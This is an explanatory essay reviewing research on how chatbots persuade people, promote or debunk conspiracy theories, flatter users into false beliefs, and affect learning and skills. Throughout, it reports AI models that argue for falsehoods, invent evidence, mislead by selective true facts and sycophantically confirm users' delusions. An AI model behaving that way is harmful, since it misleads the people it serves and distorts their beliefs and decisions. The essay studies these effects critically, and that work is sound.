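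The contest left some human strengths untested. The persuaders were strangers to their audience and could use only text, so a trusted friend or a canvasser at the door might do better. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which prevented the human persuaders from using prepared answers.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

AI persuasion could help collective knowing if it worked mainly for the truth, and an early result gave some reason to hope so. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories by answering their specific reasons for believing them. Welingelichte Kringen's *ChatGPT heeft verrassend veel invloed op je overtuigingen* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives an average fall in belief of about 20% for a chatbot that supplied such counterarguments.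 The finding surprised many people because conspiracy believers have a reputation for ignoring evidence.

The same three researchers later joined a larger team to test whether the method could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant. The standard GPT-4o, with safeguards, followed the instructions just as readily and had about the same effects.

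Participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This is perhaps partly because they had picked theories they found half-believable, so a chatbot that argued against the theory was contradicting them. People's opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it is informing them.

The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate information. In conversations that promoted a theory, false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and belief rose by about 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Sometimes the chatbot began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The instruction did not make it noticeably worse at correcting false beliefs.

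An increase of 4.6 points from mostly accurate statements is still worrying. The model could select suggestive facts, omit their context and place them side by side so that they seem to support a false conclusion, which Costello's team calls paltering. Like the propagandist's biased sample of real scientific results, paltering could pass a fact-check. The voter's one-sided briefing on the bus line raises a milder form of the same problem, and it is hard to write a rule that forbids paltering but allows the briefing.

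### Does truth have an advantage?

When a chatbot is free to lie, truth has no clear advantage over falsehood, on average, in changing people's beliefs in a single conversation. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that truth does have an advantage in some other respects.

Arguments against a theory produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The false beliefs were easy to reverse. When a second chatbot conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, and few people outside a laboratory get that kind of help.

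Arguing against the theory had its clearest advantage over arguing for it in what people were willing to tell others. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22. When the chatbot argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a post in favour rose by no more than 9 points with any of the four models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with claims that might embarrass them. If that also holds for real posts, some false beliefs will stay private, which limits the damage they do but gives other people no chance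 to challenge them.

The developer's choices made an even larger difference. The fourth experiment allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of request, though the developers of the other three had not done so.

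These results come from people who were undecided about a theory, and almost all of the theories were false. Someone who already rejects the idea that the moon landing was faked might be much harder to persuade, but the team did not test that.

### From paid participants to electorates

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the election studies, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In ordinary life, people have to notice a political message, decide to engage with it and stay with it, usually while more interesting things compete for their attention.

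Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit such an audience. They paid Meta about $200 for advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. They then ran an advertisement offering a dollar to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

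Chen's team also ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as video appeals and real campaign advertisements. This seems to conflict with the AI's win over debaters. The most likely reason is how the team instructed its chatbots, which listened, built rapport and wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation. The AI that beat the debaters wrote about that much in a single reply. A campaign that used chatbots like the team's might gain nothing over its usual advertising.

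From these results they estimated the cost of persuading one voter:

| Method | Cost of each contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video advertisement | 5 cents per view | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid recruitment on Meta | $3.68 per conversation | 5 percentage points | $74 |
| Chatbot, with a $1 payment on Meta | $2.64 per conversation | 5 percentage points | $53 |
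| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 per conversation | 5 percentage points | $48 |

An effect of 5 percentage points means one extra supporter for every 20 conversations. At $2.39 per conversation, each extra supporter costs about $48. "Persuaded" here means that someone now supports a policy, which may or may not affect how she votes.

The comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. Chen's team asked 12 experts to estimate this for advertisements. The median answer was 14%, but the team used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that the chatbots would keep their full effect. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per person. The published figures therefore cannot show that AI is cheaper,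 and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' real-world effect.

The effects also fade:

| Experiment | Straight after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, UK policy issues | Full effect of GPT-4o | 36% to 42% of it after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | 2 to 3 points | About a third after one month |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration policy | About 13 percentage points | About 5 after five weeks |
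| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, UK policy issues | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The one-month results agree even though they come from different teams, countries and topics. A campaign that reached voters a week before polling day would probably keep a good part of its effect, but one that reached them the previous autumn would have little left. Human persuaders did even worse, with their effect falling from 7.3 points to 0.4. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months.

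Opposing campaigns might also cancel each other out. If Harris's chatbot talked to Trump supporters and Trump's talked to Harris supporters, each side would lose a little enthusiasm and the margin might hardly change. Collective knowing could still suffer, because voters on both sides would have taken in dozens of new claims, some of them false, with little ability to tell which. The two sides also won't always be evenly matched. One may have more money or a better model, and on a local planning question there may be no organised opposition.

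Evidence from real elections up to 2026 shows that campaigns use these tools, but not how many votes they change. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. One of their sources is a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election from the website of Convos. It gives a favourable account of Convos's own work, so it would need independent confirmation. A proper test would offer the chatbot to a random selection of voters and compare their votes with everyone else's. None of the experiments described here did that. Lin's team worked close to real elections, but with people recruited for a study.

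The argument that audiences are hard to reach is weaker now that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Social media users also ask chatbots to settle points in public arguments. Nobody has to buy an advertisement to start these conversations, so the largest cost in Chen's calculation disappears. Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not protect them, since Chen's chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

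The reply is weaker as a warning about political campaigns, because the company that runs an ordinary chatbot, not a campaign, controls what it tells the people who open it. Hackenburg's team points out that if every side in a dispute relies on the same few models, their suppliers gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A supplier could use that influence without recruiting anyone, each time a person came back with another question. The experiments measured the effect of a single conversation about each issue, so they don't show whether further conversations would increase the effect or only restore what had faded.

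## How does AI shift beliefs when nobody asks it to?

Unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, most chatbots have no instructions to change people's minds, but they can still shift their users' opinions. A chatbot may agree with whatever the user already thinks, suggest opinions while helping her write, or make it easier for her to look up only what supports her view. Researchers have studied agreement the most, partly because developers' training methods seem to encourage it.

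### How training rewards agreement

The people who rate answers for preference training tend to like agreement. Suppose the voter asks whether her reasons for supporting the bus line are sound, and the chatbot drafts two answers. One praises her reasons and the other points out that she has forgotten the running costs. If raters prefer the praise just 55 times out of 100, training will still push the chatbot towards praise on thousands of similar questions.

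OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users complained of excessive flattery. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the existing signals that limited sycophancy.

A preference model can also fail to discourage the problem without causing it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The study used 360 artificial prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for example by confirming a doubtful claim or telling the user what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected those the preference model rated highest. The selected answers included about the same share of troubling ones as the full set.

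### What flattering answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. A model choosing at random would also have sided with the writer about half the time, so the comparison with human advice is better evidence of flattery.

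The same team then tested how flattery affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat each participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. On a seven-point scale, participants with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends than those with the disapproving one.

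The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a fair baseline hard to construct. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault because the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, so the chatbot that condemned users was no better a judge than the one that excused them. The experiment shows that people adopt the chatbot's verdict on their own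 behaviour, whether it is favourable or critical.

Flattery also affects political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four LLMs. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme in their views and more certain of them. The conversations also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to other people's.

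Rathje and colleagues found that a one-sided choice of facts made people more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Cheng's team likewise found that a warm, friendly style did not change how far a reply moved people's judgement of a dispute. So the voter's chatbot could stop complimenting her and still harden her opinion, as long as it kept giving her four arguments for the bus line and none against.

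However, one large experiment found that advice from a measurably sycophantic AI moved people away from their initial leanings on average. The 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings from economics and the social sciences, according to the study's abstract, quoted on the website Human Progress. The AI used flattering language and offered more considerations in favour of what the participant already leaned towards. Most of the experts the researchers had surveyed did not expect this result.

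A possible explanation is that even a lopsided list contains something the person had not thought of. If the voter knew four arguments for the bus line and none against, an adviser who gave her three for and one against would be flattering her but also leaving her better informed. The damage from sycophancy therefore depends on what the user would have read or thought otherwise, which researchers cannot learn from the chatbot's answers alone.

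### How a rational person can end up wrong

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether users are to blame for believing a chatbot that flatters them. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary person who starts with some degree of belief and revises it by exactly the right amount for each piece of evidence.

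In their example, a woman wonders whether vaccines are safe, which they are. She starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are. Each day the chatbot sees two news items, and it may tell her about one. Each item has a 40% chance of being alarming if vaccines are safe and a 60% chance if they are dangerous. An alarming item multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 60/40, or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. An impartial chatbot picks an item at random, so she hears more reassuring news than alarming and gradually learns the truth.

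Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks the item that best fits what she has just said. If she voices a worry, it can find an alarming item unless both are reassuring, so she hears alarming news with probability

1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

If she says she thinks vaccines are safe, she hears alarming news only when both items are alarming, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. In the model she voices each opinion as often as her current belief suggests. If she is a fraction q convinced of the danger, her chance of hearing alarming news is

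0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q.

This passes one half when q is about 0.71. The news tends to move her back toward the truth while q is below that threshold, and further away once q is above it. Three alarming items in a row would take her from 50% to 77%, past the threshold, without any false statements. Someone whose first few news items happened to be reassuring would reach the truth faster than with an impartial chatbot.

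Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

| | User who assumes the chatbot is impartial | User who knows it may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot may invent facts | More false certainty even when 10% of replies are sycophantic; half of users end up deluded when all are | Much less; clearly above the impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
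| Chatbot gives only true facts | Less than with invented facts, but still raised when 10% of replies are sycophantic | Low, but raised when at least 20% of replies are sycophantic |

Knowing that an AI flatters helps a user most when the flattery is heavy, because heavy flattery is easy to detect. Carefully chosen facts are harder to notice than invented ones, so an AI that flattered by selecting true facts misled the wary user more often than one that made things up.

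The result is less paradoxical than the paper's title suggests. The trusting user reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot picks its facts at random. The wary user understands her source, so probability theory limits how often she can go wrong. Averaged over all the levels of flattery she thought possible, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99. That risk is small for one person, but Chandra's team points out that small risks matter for products with hundreds of millions of users.

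In the model, the user also has no source except the chatbot. If the woman in the example read one randomly chosen news item for each one the chatbot picked, her tipping point would rise from 71% to about 92%. A newspaper or an argumentative colleague could provide the other items, so the people most at risk are probably those who no longer consult either.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

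AI can also shift people's views by suggesting what they might write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that offered to complete their sentences and that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people argued for that side more often in their posts, and their own views leaned further that way in a survey afterwards.

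Some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two larger experiments with 2,582 people on other public issues, including the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that it was biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not help. The extra information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, so writing the words seems to have had its own effect.

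The voter would find this kind of influence hard to detect. She can see when a chatbot is arguing for a position, but if she accepts its suggested ending to her sentence about the bus line, the opinion appears under her own name and in something close to her own words.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the assistant's bias and made it consistent. The results show that a biased assistant can shift beliefs, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of ordinary ones. A commercial assistant might have different leanings on fracking and social media, or hardly any. Estimating its effect would require measuring its leanings on each topic and how often people accept its suggestions when writing about that topic.

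### Searching by conversation

People often search for information that supports what they already believe. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao (2024) compared conversational search with ordinary web search in two experiments, with 115 and 223 participants. People who used conversational search asked more questions that favoured their existing opinion, even more so when the chatbot shared that opinion.

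The way people phrase questions to chatbots may be part of the reason. Someone using a search engine might type "bus line property tax" and get links from both sides. Someone using a chatbot is more likely to ask a full question, such as why the bus line would be good for the town, and a helpful answer to that is one-sided even if the model isn't prone to flattery. The person may then ask a follow-up that builds on the answer.

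The information in an AI's answer seems to affect beliefs more than the tone does. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an August 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The experiment varied whether AI search results favoured or opposed the system and whether the chatbot's tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes, while sycophancy had a smaller effect. This agrees with Rathje's finding about one-sided facts, although few people have firm views on ranked-choice voting.

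Both experiments by Sharma, Liao and Xiao were small, and chatbots have changed considerably since 2024. Many now search the web and link to what they find. A link to an opposing source could weaken the effect if people followed it, but the model selects which sources to show.

### Do chatbots slip past people's caution?

People normally check what others tell them for reasons to doubt it, a habit the anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes that chatbots may get past this vigilance without deceiving anyone. A person who talks fluently about kidney disease has probably spent years studying it, and a stranger who patiently helps for an hour has given up an hour. A chatbot can be just as fluent and patient without that study or sacrifice, so in a chatbot these qualities are little evidence of expertise or goodwill.

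The paper also suggests that people may rely on the chatbot to check its own answers, for instance by asking it whether an answer is reliable. It speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable. All of this is a hypothesis, and the paper makes predictions from it but does not test them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly suggests that people may sense a mind behind fluent text even when they know a chatbot is a machine. It calls this impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, which people still see when they know it isn't there.

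Experiments on flattery partly support these ideas. In one of Cheng's experiments, participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed a person had written it, but the reply changed both groups' judgement by about as much. Rathje's participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the chatbots that challenged them as highly biased.

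### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Records of real use give some idea of how often the effects seen in experiments occur. Besides testing the preference model, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models read and label the conversations instead of people.

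The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, including cases where Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day, a round number the researchers use for illustration, would include 76,000 such conversations.

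The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture or about health, and fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks about her marriage.

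These conversations most often distorted beliefs through flattery, and rarely through outright invention. Typically a user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user returned with a larger one. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as cancelling a subscription or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it.

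Measuring rates this low requires extremely accurate labels. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's labels fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a labeller could meet that standard while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. If Claude wrongly marked even 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as severe, the false alarms would outnumber all the severe cases the study reported. Claude's summaries describe recognisable and disturbing situations, which suggests that many of the cases are real, but the researchers found that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

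Other errors lower the count. The first screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not detect a belief that grew over several weeks, or a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it. Their figures are rough orders of magnitude for one company's users.

Users' ratings are more troubling than the rates of potential harm. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where the signs of harm usually included regret. People who don't know they have been misled can't report it, so a developer who trains a model on their ratings will reward misleading responses.

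Worrying conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025, even among conversations on the same subject. The researchers could not say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Reported delusions

Newspapers have described people who became convinced of extraordinary things after long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300, and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. Five families or estates had filed wrongful death lawsuits.

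These cases show that some people have had delusions that developed alongside heavy chatbot use, but not how often the chatbot was the cause. The illness could produce the heavy use, since someone at the start of a psychotic episode may sleep badly and spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. Chatbots also have so many users that some would have become ill in any given year anyway. The reported cases include no comparison group that could separate these possibilities.

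Flattery is still a plausible contributor. The transcripts show chatbots endorsing the beliefs, and Chandra's model shows how endorsement could strengthen them. An experiment that deliberately exposed vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could estimate flattery's contribution by comparing how often new delusions appear among similar people with different levels of use, or before and after a developer makes its chatbot less agreeable.

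### Friends, yes-men and wary users

People often want agreement, and many know when they are getting it. If the voter asks for encouragement and takes the answer as that, her beliefs need not change. Chandra's team reviews interviews and experiments in which some people reacted this way, taking the chatbot less seriously when they noticed the flattery, while others noticed it and approved. Awareness did not protect Torres, who continued to spiral after he came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him.

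Friends flatter too, and flattery misled powerful people long before AI. Cheng's comparison does not answer this objection, because the human advice came from newspaper columnists and strangers on Reddit, who had no friendship to protect. A fairer test would compare chatbots with advice from people's own friends. It would need to capture some advantages of friends, who may have heard the other side of the quarrel, get tired of the subject, and have to live with the consequences of bad advice. Friends also differ from one another, so one may object where another would have agreed.

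### Can developers train it away?

Much of the evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced. According to the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested their 11 models between March and August 2025. The newest was GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it claimed that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. This is OpenAI's result on its own test, but it suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it.

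The available figures are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Chandra's team uses a 2025 study's estimate that 50% to 70% of replies from several leading models are sycophantic, far above OpenAI's figures. Cheng's test recorded only whether a reply endorsed the user's action. *Pander Score* (2026) proposes a continuous measure of how far a model defers to the user, which could capture milder cases that a yes-or-no label misses.

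Training can reduce sycophancy or increase it. Jerry Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that they could reduce it by training models on simple artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became less reliable and more sycophantic. A company that wants a friendly chatbot may therefore have to test for sycophancy every time it adjusts the chatbot's personality.

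The model needs to give the same assessment of the bus line whoever is asking, and to mention the running costs even when the user would rather not hear about them. Teaching it to disagree more often would be a poor remedy, since the voter may be right. Most tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer or endorses bad behaviour, and few check which true facts it leaves out. Removing only the compliments could make a chatbot less enjoyable without reducing its effect on users' beliefs.

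## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

If a developer fixed the voter's chatbot so that it mentioned the running costs and gave everyone the same assessment of the bus line, the voter would have a better adviser. But she might still become a worse judge of such questions if she stopped working them out herself. Experiments give good reason to think that people learn less when AI does their exercises. The evidence that AI destroys skills they already have is much weaker, though people often conflate the two effects.

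### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose the voter asks a chatbot to help her read the transport department's budget. She may perform better while using it, finding a mistake she would have missed, but learn less about budgets than if she had struggled through the document alone. A retired accountant who used a chatbot to read every budget might lose her skill at reading them, which researchers call deskilling. Either woman might think she understood the budget when she had only read a clear explanation of it.

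Each effect needs its own test:

| Effect | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Better performance with the aid | The same kind of task with and without AI |
| Less learning | People who practised with AI and people who practised without it, all tested unaided |
| Loss of an existing skill | Experienced people tested unaided before and after a period of AI use, alongside similar people who did not use it |
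| Misplaced confidence | How sure people are, compared with how often they are right |

We can't infer anything about the other three from better performance with AI, and AI doesn't improve everyone's performance. Refractor's *Are Chatbots Eroding Our Thinking Abilities?* describes an experiment in which 150 business students completed one case study alone and half of them then used ChatGPT for another. ChatGPT helped students who had done badly on the first case, but those who had done well did worse with it.

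Measuring learning across a whole population is harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can test what people learned, but only in small groups. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learned. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

### Handing over a task and handing over a belief

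In ordinary cognitive offloading, people hand over a task, such as remembering a password. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that people can also hand over the work of deciding what to believe. In their definition, "belief offloading" occurs when a person adopts a belief at least partly because of an AI's output, reasons or acts on it, and keeps doing so long after the conversation.

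In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. If the chatbot only improves the wording, the user has offloaded a writing task. But if it adds that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, and the user starts an argument on that basis and months later still sees the partner's actions as signs of disrespect, the user has offloaded a belief despite asking only for help with a message.

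In another example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot which supermarket to use, and it recommends Waitrose, an expensive one. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with its well-off customers, although a cheaper shop would have suited the newcomer's values better. Someone who asked the chatbot to compare prices and quality, and then chose a shop themselves, would have offloaded only the search.

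A test of skill would miss belief offloading, because the person with the grievance may write as well as ever. But belief offloading is hard to distinguish from ordinary reliance on others, since people also form lasting beliefs from what a doctor or a newspaper tells them, and nobody could manage without doing so. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates and frames claims rather than passing on a belief that someone else holds. However, a newspaper columnist also frames claims in ways her readers would never have considered. It may matter more whether the reader can give reasons for the belief and would drop it if those reasons failed.

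The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it can't show how common belief offloading is. Researchers could find out by asking people, some months after a conversation with an AI, why they hold a belief and what would change their minds.

### Practising with the answers at hand

In the best-known experiment on learning, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 high-school mathematics students and gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better than the others on the practice problems. But on a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access to it.

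Another group used a version of the tutor with safeguards: it was instructed to give hints rather than full answers, and it had guidance from teachers for each problem. These students did 127% better than the group without AI in practice, but about the same on the exam. The safeguards therefore removed most of the harm, but the tutor did not clearly improve learning. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much it helped students learn.

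Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among software developers. They randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed them. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

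The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a developer needs to check an AI's work. The Decoder notes that the developers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. Those who used AI only to ask about concepts learned more than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose for themselves how to use AI, and the groups were small because the study had only 52 people.

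Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that even a few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once it is gone. In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then did three more on their own, with the AI removed without warning. People who had used it solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the group without AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

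Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. In a second experiment, with 667 people, they screened everyone on easy problems beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

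In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, far more than the people who had never been offered it. Leaving the AI unused can't have improved their fractions, so these participants were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups had performed similarly on the easy problems. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

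Liu's sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so the participants are very unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions. They had less practice and may have been less patient. Everyone received the same payment however many problems they solved, so some people may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

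Outside formal lessons, people use AI to learn about whatever interests them. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had people learn about nutrition for eight days using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries turned off. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points on the final test and the Google group 12.9, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished the study, so even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret.

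The participants' diaries say more about how they learned:

| What participants described | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing information by the credibility of its source | 0% | 31% |
| Checking it against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away a finished product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |

One ChatGPT user, who had always found meal planning overwhelming, intended to keep using ChatGPT for it after the study. That may be sensible, since not everyone who wants to eat well wants to become an expert on nutrition. The lack of checking is more worrying, because a person who never looks at a second source is unlikely to notice a bad answer.

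*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect on a much larger scale, in millions of student interactions with a commercial maths platform. It compares problems that are easier to give to a chatbot with ones that are harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study is observational, so its conclusion depends on nothing else having changed for those problems at the same time, but it makes Bastani's result less likely to be specific to one set of classrooms.

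AI help does not always reduce learning. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer*, people who had used AI on earlier cases were more accurate when working without it than people who had never had AI help. Perhaps seeing the AI's verdict helped people learn if they had first tried to diagnose the case themselves, but did little for those who just copied it.

### Doctors and news readers

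Deskilling is harder to study because researchers have to find people who already have a skill and follow them while they use AI. The most widely cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

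If the doctors caused that fall by becoming less watchful, it matters a great deal, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain the fall. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept the skill and paid less attention, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The result is also only indirect evidence about chatbots, because the system highlights shapes in an image.

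The study closest to everyday judgement is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), which followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with photographs were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search the web and was meant to lead them to the right answer, and finally judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

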